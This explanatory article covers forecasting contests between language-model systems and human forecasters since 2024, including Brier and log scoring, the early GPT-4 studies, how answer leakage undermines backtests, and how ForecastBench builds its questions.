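# Live forecasting contests between AI systems and people since 2024

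## What a forecasting contest measures, and how language models came to enter

In a forecasting contest, entrants give probabilities for future events, and the organisers score those probabilities once the outcomes are known. For a long time the entrants were people. Since mid-2024 there have also been ongoing contests for programs built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people and machines predict, runs ForecastBench, a benchmark with new questions every two weeks. Metaculus, a website where anyone can post probabilities on open questions, runs tournaments for automated entrants, or bots. Both organisers also collect forecasts from people to compare with those from the programs.

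In a 2023 tournament, researchers found no statistically significant difference between the performance of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and that of answering 50% to every question. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, meaning that the data showed no statistically significant difference. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, now rates models as close to the best people, a year after the forecaster argued that they could not compete. But it describes their recent tournament successes as "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

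Forecasting has an advantage over exams as a test, because nobody can have memorised answers that don't exist yet. A layman can also check an expert's forecast by waiting for the outcome. This interests people who work on AI safety, who want to know how anyone can supervise a system whose judgement is better than their own.

### Scoring a probability

Contests consist of forecasting questions, and the quality of a question depends on its resolution criteria, the rules that settle what counts as a yes. *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities* (Schoenegger and Park, 2023) reprints a complete example from Metaculus. Forecasters had to say how likely it was that the US House of Representatives would vote, before October 1, 2023, on a Republican resolution to remove its Speaker, Kevin McCarthy. The resolution had to be both introduced and voted on before the deadline. A Democrat's resolution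 did not count, and the result of the vote did not matter. The House held such a vote and removed McCarthy on October 3, so the answer was No, and forecasters who correctly expected the vote but overlooked the deadline lost points.

Forecasters answer with a probability instead of a yes or no. A single probability is hard to call wrong, since things with an 80% chance fail to happen one time in five, so scores are meaningful mainly as averages over many questions. The usual measure is the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the forecast as a number between 0 and 1, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Somebody who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 every time, so any forecaster with real information ought to average less than 0.25.

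The main alternative is the log score, the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not | Log score, event happens | Log score, event does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

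The Brier score and the log score differ mostly in how heavily they penalize a confident mistake. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but under the log score, a single forecast of 0% on something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Metaculus bases its scores on logarithms, including the head-to-head score it uses to compare bots and people.

Under both rules a forecaster does best, on average, by stating what she really believes. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, was after exactly this. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complains that forecasters often found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. (His formula adds up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2. The version in use today for yes/no questions is half of that.)

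The proof takes a few lines. Say the forecaster believes the chance is p and reports f. With probability p she will score (1 − f)², and with probability 1 − p she will score f². Her expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term, p(1 − p), is the uncertainty of the event, which the forecaster cannot change. The first, (f − p)², is zero when f = p and positive otherwise. If she believes the probability is 0.8 and forecasts 0.8, she expects a penalty of 0.16. Forecasting 1 raises it to 0.20, and forecasting 0.5 raises it to 0.25. Her honest forecast has the lowest expected penalty because the error is squared. If the contest used the plain distance between forecast and outcome, she would expect a penalty of 0.32 for forecasting 0.8 and only 0.20 for forecasting 1, so everyone would round to 0 or 1. The log score also rewards honesty, since its expected value,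 p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − f), is highest when f = p.

Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if an honest forecast has an expected score at least as good as any other, and "strictly proper" if only the honest forecast has the best expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) give the general theory in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. They also warn that scores are directly comparable only when the forecasters answered exactly the same questions, which matters a good deal for contests between machines and people. A 0.10 on easy questions may reflect less skill than a 0.20 on hard ones. Proper rules encourage honesty in forecasters who want the best expected score, but someone who only cares about finishing first may do better by gambling on extreme forecasts.

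A good score requires both calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, the events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. They discriminate well if they give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. For example, suppose three people forecast rain for ten days, and it rains on three of them. Ada says 30% every day, so she is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones. Ben says 60% on five days, three of which are wet, and 0% on the other five, which are all dry. He is as well calibrated as Ada and can partly tell wet days from dry ones. Cleo says 60% on every wet day and 40% on every dry one. She discriminates perfectly but is poorly calibrated, because it always rains when she says 60% and never when she says 40%. Ada's Brier score is 0.21, Cleo's is 0.16 and Ben's is 0.12,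 where lower is better.

A forecaster who, like Ada, knows only how often something usually happens will be well calibrated. Brier cautioned that a good match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies does not by itself make forecasts useful. He thought the most useful forecasts are generally those near 0 or 1.

### The people on the other side

What "better than humans" means in this field depends on which humans the AI systems are compared with. The contests use the general public, crowd forecasts, Pros and superforecasters, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

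In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) use "the public" to mean survey respondents with little or no forecasting experience, and take the median of their answers to each question. A crowd forecast also combines many people's judgments, but those people chose to take part. Examples are the median of all forecasts on a Metaculus question and the price on a prediction market, where traders buy and sell bets on the outcome.

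Crowds of this kind are hard to beat because of how the median performs over many questions. On any single yes/no question, about half the members are always on the better side of the median. But suppose three people forecast three events, all of which happen. Each time one of them says 90%, one 60% and one 30%, and they rotate so that everybody takes each position once. Each person averages a Brier score of 0.22. The median is 60% each time and scores 0.16, which beats all three. Their errors cancel, and squaring the errors penalizes big misses heavily, so a forecast that never misses by much scores better than people who are very accurate one week and far off the next.

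This depends on people being wrong in different directions. If everyone has read the same misleading article, the median of a thousand forecasts repeats its error. It also depends on nobody being much better than the rest. If the same person had said 90% every time, she would have scored 0.01, far better than the median.

Some people are consistently better at forecasting than others. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, psychologists at the University of Pennsylvania, ran large forecasting tournaments from 2011 to 2015 as part of a competition funded by the US intelligence community. Each year they named the most accurate 2% or so of their volunteers superforecasters and put them in teams. The superforecasters kept their edge in later years, instead of losing it as they would have if they had only been lucky. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, still selects superforecasters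 by their records, and they are the top human reference on ForecastBench. Metaculus pays its own experts, called Pros, whom it also selects by their records, and has them compete against bots. Pros and superforecasters are different groups that can be ranked only roughly against each other, so a bot that matches one has not necessarily matched the other.

Nearly all of these comparisons combine the human forecasts into an aggregate, even when the forecasters are experts. A single model run once against the median of dozens of people has a disadvantage unrelated to how well it reasons.

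### The first trials

*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) was one of the first large tests of language models on this kind of forecasting, though it did not run live. The researchers collected 6,707 questions from Metaculus and two other forecasting sites into a dataset called Autocast. Forecasting appealed to them partly because forecasts are hard to make but easy to evaluate later. More than half the questions had already resolved, so the team had to reconstruct what a forecaster could have known at the time. They supplied more than 200 gigabytes of news articles ordered by date, let the models retrieve only articles from before each question closed, and tested them on questions that resolved between mid-2021 and mid-2022.

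The models did badly. On true/false questions, the best model got 65% right, compared with 92% for the human crowd and 50% for guessing. On multiple-choice questions, the best model got 37% and the crowd got 81%. Encouragingly, access to the news helped, and larger models with that access tended to do better. Models with neither news nor training on past forecasting questions scored between 45% and 55% on true/false questions, about the same as guessing.

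The gap was real, but the 92% overstates how well the crowd could predict events in advance. Zou and colleagues used the crowd's last forecast before each question closed, when the outcome was often nearly settled. Percent correct is also a crude measure, since it counts a 51% forecast and a 99% forecast as the same answer. The design works only for models that learned nothing about the test period in training. *AutoCast++* (2023), a follow-up on the same questions, excludes newer language models because their training data might have included the answers.

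Schoenegger and Park avoided that problem by entering GPT-4 in a tournament while it was running. The Metaculus Quarterly Cup of July to October 2023 had 843 participants and 51 questions, 23 of them yes/no questions that the researchers could use. For each one, they gave GPT-4 the site's background text and resolution criteria, told it to act as a superforecaster and consider base rates, and entered its probability. The model had no internet access and made only one forecast per question. For a fair comparison, they used the crowd's median at the end of the same day, when typically 37 people had answered.

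GPT-4 averaged a Brier score of 0.20 and the crowd 0.07. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger suggest reading such scores as a share of the distance from always saying 50% to perfect foresight. By that measure the crowd scored 72% and GPT-4 20%. GPT-4 was significantly less accurate than the crowd (p = 0.003), but not significantly more accurate than always saying 50% (p = 0.23). Schoenegger and Park found no significant evidence that the model was simply hedging towards 50%. GPT-4 was also not significantly more accurate on questions where the prompt included the crowd's median.

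GPT-4's forecasts were not significantly better than assigning 50% to every question, but with only 23 questions, this is weak evidence that it had no forecasting skill. The evidence that it did worse than the human crowd is much stronger. Besides judgement, however, the crowd had the advantages of access to the news and a few dozen members. Schoenegger and Park themselves noted the advantage of numbers, and the obvious next step was to test a crowd of models.

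*Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human forecasters in the Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. Twelve models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, answered 31 yes/no questions three times each, within two days of a question's opening. The machine forecast was the median of all their answers, and the human forecast was the site's median, from a tournament with 925 participants. The machine forecast scored 0.20 and the human forecast 0.19, with no significant difference (p = 0.85). The machine forecast also beat the 50% baseline (p = 0.026).

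Schoenegger and colleagues conclude that models can rival a human crowd through simple aggregation, but their results support a much weaker claim. A follow-up test for equivalence could only rule out differences larger than 0.081, bounds that they describe as wide. That is about a third of the gap between the score for always answering 50% and a perfect score. The models' score of 0.20 was the same as GPT-4's alone in the previous tournament, while the human crowd's score worsened from 0.07 to 0.19. The questions were different, and perhaps harder, so comparing the two studies can't show whether the models improved.

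Aggregation may not have helped much either. GPT-4 alone scored 0.15 on these questions, better than both crowds, though not significantly so. The machine median beat nine of its twelve members, but again not significantly. One likely reason is that the models shared a lean towards yes, and a median cannot cancel an error that most of its members make. Their average forecast was 57%, but only 14 of the 31 events happened. In a second experiment, the team showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the human median and let them revise their forecasts. GPT-4 improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2 from 0.22 to 0.15, but a plain average of the human and machine forecasts did better still.

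By early 2024, language models had clearly lost one live contest against people and drawn another, on a total of 54 questions. Danny Halawi and colleagues had also built a system with news search that came close to the crowd, but on questions that had already resolved. Karger and colleagues later objected that the silicon-crowd study had too few questions for much statistical power and that its tournament ran only once, while new models kept arriving. They created ForecastBench as a contest that runs continuously. In July 2024, superforecasters answered 200 of its questions, drawn from a set of 1,000 that the models had to answer in full. Metaculus opened the first of its tournaments for bots the same month.

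## Why questions must be asked before the answer exists

The quick way to test a forecaster is to ask about events that have already happened. Researchers choose a past date, give the system only what people could have read by then, and score its forecasts as soon as the model has run, instead of waiting the weeks or months a live contest needs. They call this a backtest, or sometimes pastcasting. Zou and colleagues tested their Autocast models this way, as did Halawi's team with its news-searching system.

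In a backtest, it is hard to keep the answers away from the system. Leakage occurs when information from after the forecast date reaches it by any route. The model may have learned the outcome in training, its search tool may find it, or the question itself may give it away. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) collected examples of all three in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. They say they have no proof that leakage explains any particular result, but they argue that nobody can tell how far to trust a good backtest score while leakage remains possible.

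### Answers learned in training

Every language model has a knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. A model may reproduce the outcome of an earlier event from that text instead of forecasting it, so backtesters usually keep to questions that resolved after the cutoff. This works only if the date is right. Developers publish cutoffs to warn users that a model's information may be out of date, and they don't guarantee that the training text contains nothing later. Some developers, such as Mistral, publish no cutoff. A published cutoff may also cover only the main body of training text, not the user feedback that developers collect afterwards to refine the model.

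A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 had a stated cutoff of October 2023 and denied knowing about anything later. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to November 15. They admit that this isn't conclusive, because newspapers were already discussing the visit in October and the model may have guessed the day. Developers can also include later facts in the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. Anthropic's chatbot reportedly had a cutoff of November 2024 and a system prompt that mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025.

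A model's release date is the only strict limit on its training data, as long as the developer doesn't alter the model afterwards. Paleka and colleagues suggest using that date or leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compares models told to ignore what they know with models that really lack the knowledge, and finds that the instruction is no substitute for real ignorance. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) points out that larger models memorise more, so the problem is likely to be worse for the models people most want to test.

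### How much a memory is worth

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff is an uninformative test of whether it has memorised answers. They scored five leading models on ForecastBench market questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so that none could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of their questions than on the later half, by up to 0.061 in Brier score relative to the crowd.

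They attribute this to recency. A model whose training ended in December has more relevant information about January than about the following summer, even if it hasn't seen any of the answers. But memorised answers would produce the same pattern in the scores. Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone can't separate the two explanations, however many questions there are. If a model has a Brier score of 0.12 on old questions, its score without memorised answers could be 0.12 or anything worse, and every value fits the data equally well.

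They also work out how much a partial memory helps. Say the model's honest forecast would be h, the outcome is o, and a vague memory moves the forecast a fraction w of the way towards the outcome:

f = (1 − w)h + wo

If memory of the outcome moves a model's forecast a fraction w of the way from its honest forecast to the truth, the remaining error is (1 − w) times the honest error. The Brier score is then (1 − w)² times the honest score, which is a reduction by a share w(2 − w). For example, an honest forecaster who gives 40% to something that happens gets a Brier score of 0.36. A memory that moves the forecast halfway to the truth makes it 70% and cuts the score by three quarters, to 0.09. For a given w, the score falls by the most points where the honest forecast would have been badly wrong, so whether the surprising questions leak matters more than how many questions leak.

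To test this against a known answer, Zhang and Stadie planted leaks themselves. They trained two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B, on the same 95 million tokens (word fragments) of extra text, including news-style articles about ForecastBench questions, but cut the outcomes out of the articles for one copy. Across 988 questions, they randomly varied the number of articles per question from none to 64.

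| Articles about the question | Improvement in Brier score from knowing the outcomes |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 1 | about 0.01 |
| 16 | about 0.04 |
| 64 | 0.063 |

With 64 articles, the improvement was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. These exact figures may not hold for other models or for ordinary training, because the experiment covered only one model and extra training on a finished model may work differently. But even one article made a difference, and a real event can generate thousands.

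Correcting a real backtest requires an outside reference, and the best is a second model that can't have memorised any of the questions but whose knowledge goes stale at a similar rate. Suppose the model under test scores 0.10 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.16 on those after, where lower is better, while the clean model scores 0.14 and 0.16 on the same two sets. The clean model's score worsens by 0.02, which must be due to stale knowledge. The tested model's score worsens by 0.06, so the other 0.04 is the estimated inflation. Adding this to the measured score of 0.10 gives an adjusted score of 0.14.

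The leakage estimate depends heavily on the choice of clean model. With a carefully matched one, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in their main test case. When they instead used GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much weaker model with less recent knowledge, the estimate rose to 0.055.

If no good match exists, a sudden jump in error at the cutoff can suggest leakage, because legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, whereas memorised outcomes end at the cutoff. The jump measures leakage only around that date, so it can't correct a whole backtest. Zhang and Stadie found one such jump among the leading models, for GPT-5.5. ForecastBench keeps the forecasts that older GPT models made live, which can't contain leaks. GPT-5.5's advantage over them was 0.078 larger in the 90 days before its December 2025 cutoff than in the 90 days after. A comparison with other companies' models gave a difference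 of only 0.034, which wasn't significant.

Several other models showed no significant leakage, but the matched tests could reliably detect only inflation of roughly 0.05 to 0.10 or more. Much smaller differences decide who is ahead in comparisons between AI systems and experts.

### Search results from the future

A forecaster needs news, so most systems can search the web. In a backtest, the search must exclude anything published after the forecast date, usually with the search engine's own date filter. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested such filters on 393 resolved Metaculus questions. They searched Google for pages from before each question opened and had a language model check nearly 39,000 pages for later information. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a major clue, and for 41%, at least one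 gave the answer outright. DuckDuckGo was worse, at 81% and 55%.

Date-filtered searches leak later information mostly because web pages change. For a question opened in 2021 on whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, the filtered search returned a missile database that first appeared in 2017 but had since been updated to list launches through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose text didn't reveal the answer, but a "related articles" box next to it had news of a launch in December 2023. Checking the date printed on a page doesn't always catch the problem, since one page that claimed a last update in 2020 mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. A page can also reveal an answer by leaving something out. For a question on whether the US and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search found a CNN timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025 and included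 no war, which implied that the answer was no.

El Lahib and colleagues then gave the pages to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and had it forecast 93 questions from 2025. With only clean pages, it averaged a Brier score of 0.242, about the same as with no pages and hardly better than always saying 50%. With pages that contained major clues or the answer, it averaged 0.108. Leaks would improve scores less in an ordinary backtest, because the researchers chose questions for which the search had found the answer. The same model graded the pages and made the forecasts, so it could have misread a page the same way twice.

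Another problem is that Google ranks even correctly dated old pages with today's algorithm, which may reflect what later turned out to matter. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, the first result had the wrong date. The second was about how the Electoral College works, which few people searching for that date in 2019 would have wanted. It became relevant on January 6, 2021, when a mob attacked the US Capitol during the count of the electoral votes. A search for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the Wuhan Institute of Virology, although Wuhan is a very large city and the institute became world-famous only with the Covid-19 pandemic. A search for "June 18", the date of the Battle of Waterloo, returned no results about battles.

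Paleka and colleagues strongly suspect that hindsight caused these rankings, but nobody outside Google can prove it. If they are right, a search for Wuhan that ranks virology near the top gives a forecaster a hint about 2020, even when every page in the results is older. Deleting pages that contain later information would not remove the hint. Simple keyword matching, which doesn't learn which pages are important, would avoid the problem but find worse pages.

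Many backtesters have a second model read the search results and remove those that leak, which catches many leaks but not all. In *OracleProto* (2026), an audit of 10,000 results that had passed the filter found 137 leaks, or 1.37%. But a forecaster reads many results per question, and one leak can be enough to reveal the answer. If 1.37% of results leak at random, a forecaster who reads 50 has about an even chance of seeing at least one leak. Real leaks probably cluster on certain questions, so the odds are lower for most questions and higher for a few. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, a model audited the search results and flagged at least one on 14 of the 76 questions that used web search, but nobody verified its judgments by hand.

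Filtering can also distort the evidence in the other direction. A newspaper might publish an article that predicts the wrong outcome, then later update it with the right one. A forecaster at the time would have read the misleading version, but in the backtest the filter removes the article, so the system avoids a mistake it might have made.

### Questions that give away their answers

The choice of questions can reveal the answers even if the model has no knowledge of the outcomes and never searches. Paleka and colleagues compare a backtest to a visit from a time traveller. If someone from 2035 asks you to bet on whether humans will discover alien life before 2040, and she already knows the result, you should bet yes, because she couldn't know that the answer was no until 2040.

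Real questions have the same flaw. In 2021, one could reasonably ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A 2025 backtest could use this question because her death had settled it. But she would have turned 100 in 2026, so "no" was the only answer anyone could have confirmed by 2025. A system can deduce this answer from the question's inclusion in the backtest, without any information about her death. Halawi's team used questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. The Sudan question could resolve that early only if the war happened. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the team's questions had resolved early in this way, as had at least 10% of those in another benchmark, PROPHET.

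When researchers write questions after the events, they tend to leave out some outcomes. Suppose a company shuts down in early 2025. Someone writing questions in 2024 might well have asked about its revenue in the third quarter of 2025, and the correct answer would be zero. But someone who writes questions from the news of late 2025 will find few articles about the company and probably won't think to ask. The test then omits failed companies, and a forecaster who assumes that firms survive scores better than she should.

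News articles also report what happened far more often than what didn't. The Daily Oracle benchmark uses a language model to write questions from news articles. One of its questions is whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. It's hard to imagine anyone asking this in October. Paleka and colleagues judged over 90% of the questions to be too specific in this way, though they say the judgment is subjective.

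Researchers also tested how well a model could score on Daily Oracle from the wording of the questions alone. They took a small language model from 2021, gave it no news, and trained it on earlier Daily Oracle questions. It chose the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The same method got 55% on questions that people had written in advance on Metaculus, not much better than a coin toss, so the model had not learned from Daily Oracle how to predict the news.

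Their remedy is to include a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. This removes the questions about the Queen and the Sudanese civil war, but it doesn't recover questions that nobody thought to write.

### The AIA Forecaster

The most careful attempt to show expert-level forecasting in a backtest is *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), from a laboratory at the hedge fund Bridgewater. In their system, several copies of OpenAI's o3 model search the news and forecast separately, and another step combines their answers. On 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024, the system had a Brier score of 0.1076 and the superforecasters' median scored 0.1110. The difference isn't significant (p = 0.15), and Alur and colleagues call the two indistinguishable. But the superforecasters answered in 2024, when nobody knew the outcomes, while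 the system answered after the events and could search a web that contained many of the outcomes.

When the researchers asked a search service about the fashion company Tapestry with a cutoff of July 21, 2024, it returned the company's share price from July 2025. To find such leaks, they used a language model to check the search results, then reviewed 502 of its classifications by hand. They estimate that 1.65% of all search results contained a leak.

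The hand check suggests a slightly higher leak rate than the estimated 1.65%. Of the 421 responses the checking model had passed as clean, 9 (2.1%) leaked, as did 16 (20%) of the 81 it had flagged. Any average of those two rates would be at least 2.1%, so the estimate looks low, unless it counts something other than these responses.

Either way, the effect on the score matters more than the share. Alur and colleagues ran two tests on a version of the system without its final steps, which scored 0.1159. Removing everything the checker had flagged raised the score to 0.1161. Replacing the system's forecast with 50% on every question with five or more flags raised it to 0.1166. Both increases are much smaller than the 0.0034 gap between the full system and the superforecasters, so the leaks the checker found can't explain the result.

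There may be other leaks. The checker missed 9 of the 25 leaks that people found in the sample, and it looked for later facts, which wouldn't reveal a ranking shaped by hindsight. In a related comparison, search improved the system's score from 0.123 to 0.114. If undetected leaks caused even two fifths of this gain, the system's small lead over the superforecasters would disappear. The training data are a lesser worry, though the researchers give o3's cutoff as May 31, 2024 in one place and October 2023 in another. Both dates are earlier than the questions, but the first leaves a gap of less than two months, and Paleka and colleagues recommend a few months.

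A result that Alur and colleagues threw out illustrates the danger better. They tested several models on a second backtest, built from actively traded prediction markets. The best score, 0.1076, came from gpt-oss-120b, the same open model that El Lahib and colleagues had used. The next best model scored 0.1195 and the market price 0.1106, so a team that chose its model by backtest score alone would have picked gpt-oss-120b. On inspection, 17% of its news searches had leaked, affecting 57% of the questions, and Alur and colleagues call its performance a mirage.

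The system was also tested live, which is the only way to rule out leakage. Every night for a week in August 2025, it forecast 250 randomly chosen open markets. By August 26, 64 markets had closed. The system scored 0.1002 on them and the market price scored 0.1111 (lower is better), a difference too small to distinguish from luck with so few questions. In the earlier backtest on traded markets, the system had trailed the market, 0.126 to 0.111. The live result is mildly reassuring, because a system that depended on leaks should have done worse against the market once they were gone.

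But the live check doesn't test the main claim, that the system matches superforecasters, because no superforecasters took part. All 64 markets also closed within about eleven days of the first forecast. On 1,750 forecasts for markets that were still open, the researchers could measure only how close the system came to the market price, not whether it was right. The evidence for the main claim therefore comes entirely from the backtest. It's good evidence by the standards of backtests, and the result is probably not far wrong, but the comparison is so close that a little undetected leakage could reverse it.

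### Freezing the past

Researchers still have good reasons to use backtests. A team with ten versions of a search tool can't wait six months to find out which is best. Live scores from different months are also based on different questions, so it's hard to tell from them whether this year's model is better than last year's. A backtest can give both models the same questions. Backtests also have far more questions to draw on. The Bridgewater team's backtest on traded markets had 1,610 forecasts, from 322 markets at five dates each, compared with 64 in its live check.

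A clean backtest needs questions that resolved between the model's training cutoff and today. This window is narrowing as developers train on more recent text and release models more often, leaving fewer usable questions. It may disappear altogether if developers start updating models continuously.

Newer designs try to keep the speed while controlling what the model can search, most of them by replacing the live web with a frozen copy. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a fixed archive of Reddit posts written before the forecast date and compares its forecast with the Polymarket price at that moment. *FutureSim* (2026) uses 7.36 million news articles. The model can search about 7.12 million from the start, and the rest arrive day by day over a simulated 88 days. Its builders first looked at ordinary search services and found problems with their date filters.

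Bench to the Future, by the company FutureSearch, was an early design of this kind. It stores web pages collected before the questions resolved, so the pages don't include later updates. However, according to El Lahib and colleagues, the system still sends each search to live Google and then returns only the pages in its store. Because the search ranking isn't frozen, the "jan 6" problem remains, as FutureSearch acknowledges. Its successor, BTF-2, also collects pages for each question while the question is still open. Questions for a new period therefore have to be planned in advance, and models trained later will need a new set.

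Frozen archives have a different weakness, because the system can only find what somebody saved. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) makes this objection and filters the live web instead. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, object that this filter has access to the correct answer. It can therefore remove a genuine prediction because it was right, as it did with a forecast of award nominations from two days before the announcement.

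Wang and colleagues combine the two approaches in their benchmark, FABench. Its first 287 questions all have a forecast date of July 1, 2026. At least half of each set of search results comes from an archive of 20 million news pages and several hundred old versions of Wikipedia articles, all from before that date, and the ranking uses only word statistics from the archive. The other results come from the live web. A language model screens each live page without seeing the question or the answer, and withholds the page if it contains later information or if its timing is unclear. In the tests with only web search, it withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. When the researchers repeated 3,087 reviews with more computing effort, the more thorough review flagged 14 pages as leaks that the ordinary review had let through.

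This is about as clean as live pages are likely to get, but some gaps remain. Today's search engine still picks the live pages for screening, so hindsight can affect which old pages appear. Wang and colleagues disclose that some of the questions were written by people or programs that could see the outcomes. No archive can remove what a model learned in training. All the models have stated training cutoffs before July 2026, but most came out after that month. Wang and colleagues point out that the best of them scored only about 0.20 without search, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. That rules out wholesale memorisation, but it wouldn't reveal faint memories of a few surprising events, which Zhang and Stadie found to be worth most.

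*ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) gives models search results that were saved before the questions resolved. Starting on September 14, 2026, the researchers took 150 open questions from prediction markets, ran searches on each every two days through four commercial search services, and stored the results. Once the questions had resolved, models could read the stored results in order, as if the events were still to come. Both the text and the ranking date from the time of the search, so neither can contain hindsight. Choosing questions that were still open also prevents logical leakage.

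Tao and colleagues also used the recordings for comparison with a conventional backtest. For 60 questions, they repeated the same searches after the outcomes were known, with the services' date filters on, and gave the results to Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Search results | Questions with the outcome all but stated | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily, recorded while the questions were open | 10% | 0.224 |
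| Tavily, repeated later with date filter | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, repeated later with date filter | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper, repeated later with date filter | 43% | 0.194 |

The 10% in the first row is mostly false alarms and facts that were already public, such as a film's review score having passed the threshold in the question. Exa's filter removes pages with a late date but lets through undated pages, which made up most of its results. With those results, a model that was barely better than chance on evidence without leaks appeared to be an outstanding forecaster.

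ForecastGym's protection against leaked answers has two drawbacks. A model must be older than the questions, so each new model needs a new batch, which brings back some of the waiting. The model also can't run its own searches and reads only what the stored queries found, so a system that is unusually good at searching gets no credit for it. This is a serious omission, because Tao and colleagues attribute far more of the models' worst shortfalls against the market to missing information than to misreading it.

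### What live questions don't cure

Asking before the answer exists prevents every kind of leak, since no training text or web page can report something that hasn't happened. The first drawback is that a question about the next year takes a year to score, and by then the developer has usually replaced the model. Organisers who want results sooner have to ask about the near future, and skill at predicting the next week may not carry over to predicting the next year.

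Waiting for answers also keeps samples small. If the difference between two forecasters' Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.1 across questions, the average difference over 64 independent questions has a standard error of 0.0125. That is about four times the 0.003 gap between the AIA Forecaster and the superforecasters. A true difference of that size would reach two standard errors only after about 4,400 questions.

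The questions are also correlated. In September 2024, a forecaster might have faced dozens of questions about American policy in 2025, nearly all of which depended on who won the presidential election. An honest forecaster would have averaged over both possible winners. Someone who treated one candidate's victory as certain would have either been badly wrong on nearly all of them or beaten every honest competitor.

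Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with coins. A hidden fair toss decides whether every coin in a contest has a 2/3 or a 1/3 chance of landing heads. One forecaster gives every coin a 2/3 chance of heads, another says 1/3, and an honest one says 1/2. Their average log scores (higher is better) are as follows.

| Forecast | If the coins favour heads | If the coins favour tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 |
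| Always 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 |
| Always 1/2 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score over the two cases, yet with enough coins she almost never wins. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest said that he had exploited this by arranging his answers to maximise his chance of coming first. The same effect can shape a leaderboard of language models without anyone intending it. If fifty models enter with different biases, the top one is likely to be one whose bias happened to match that year's outcomes. Adding questions about the same year doesn't help much, so the better remedy is to repeat the contest over separate periods, which takes longer.

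Finally, live questions favour models with later training cutoffs, even over models that reason equally well. Zhang and Stadie tested five models on questions from after their cutoffs, so none had access to the answers, but four still did better on the events closest to their training. A model may also fall in the rankings as it ages, with no change in its judgement. Access to news presumably narrows the gap, but a newer model doesn't have to search for information that was in its training data. When a new model beats an older one in the same round, some of the improvement may come from more recent knowledge.

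## How ForecastBench generates, asks and scores its questions

ForecastBench needs very little human labour. A program collects questions every night, publishes a batch every two weeks, and scores the forecasts as the outcomes come in. Half the questions in a batch are market questions, which people wrote for other forecasting sites. The program makes the other half, called dataset questions, by filling in templates with public statistics.

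### Bananas and the weather

Karger and colleagues' example of a market question in ForecastBench is one that Metaculus opened in November 2018, on whether the Cavendish banana would fall below half of world banana exports in any year up to 2034. The Cavendish dominates exports, but a fungus is spreading through the plantations. ForecastBench's program copied the question along with its background text, resolution criteria and crowd forecast, which was 48% on July 12, 2024. ForecastBench will accept Metaculus's eventual answer.

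Market questions also come from the prediction markets Polymarket and Manifold, and from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a forecasting site run by a research organisation. The program favours heavily traded questions, which tend to be of higher quality, and a language model rejects unsuitable ones. The model's instructions give "Daily coinflip" and "Will I get into MIT?" as examples to reject.

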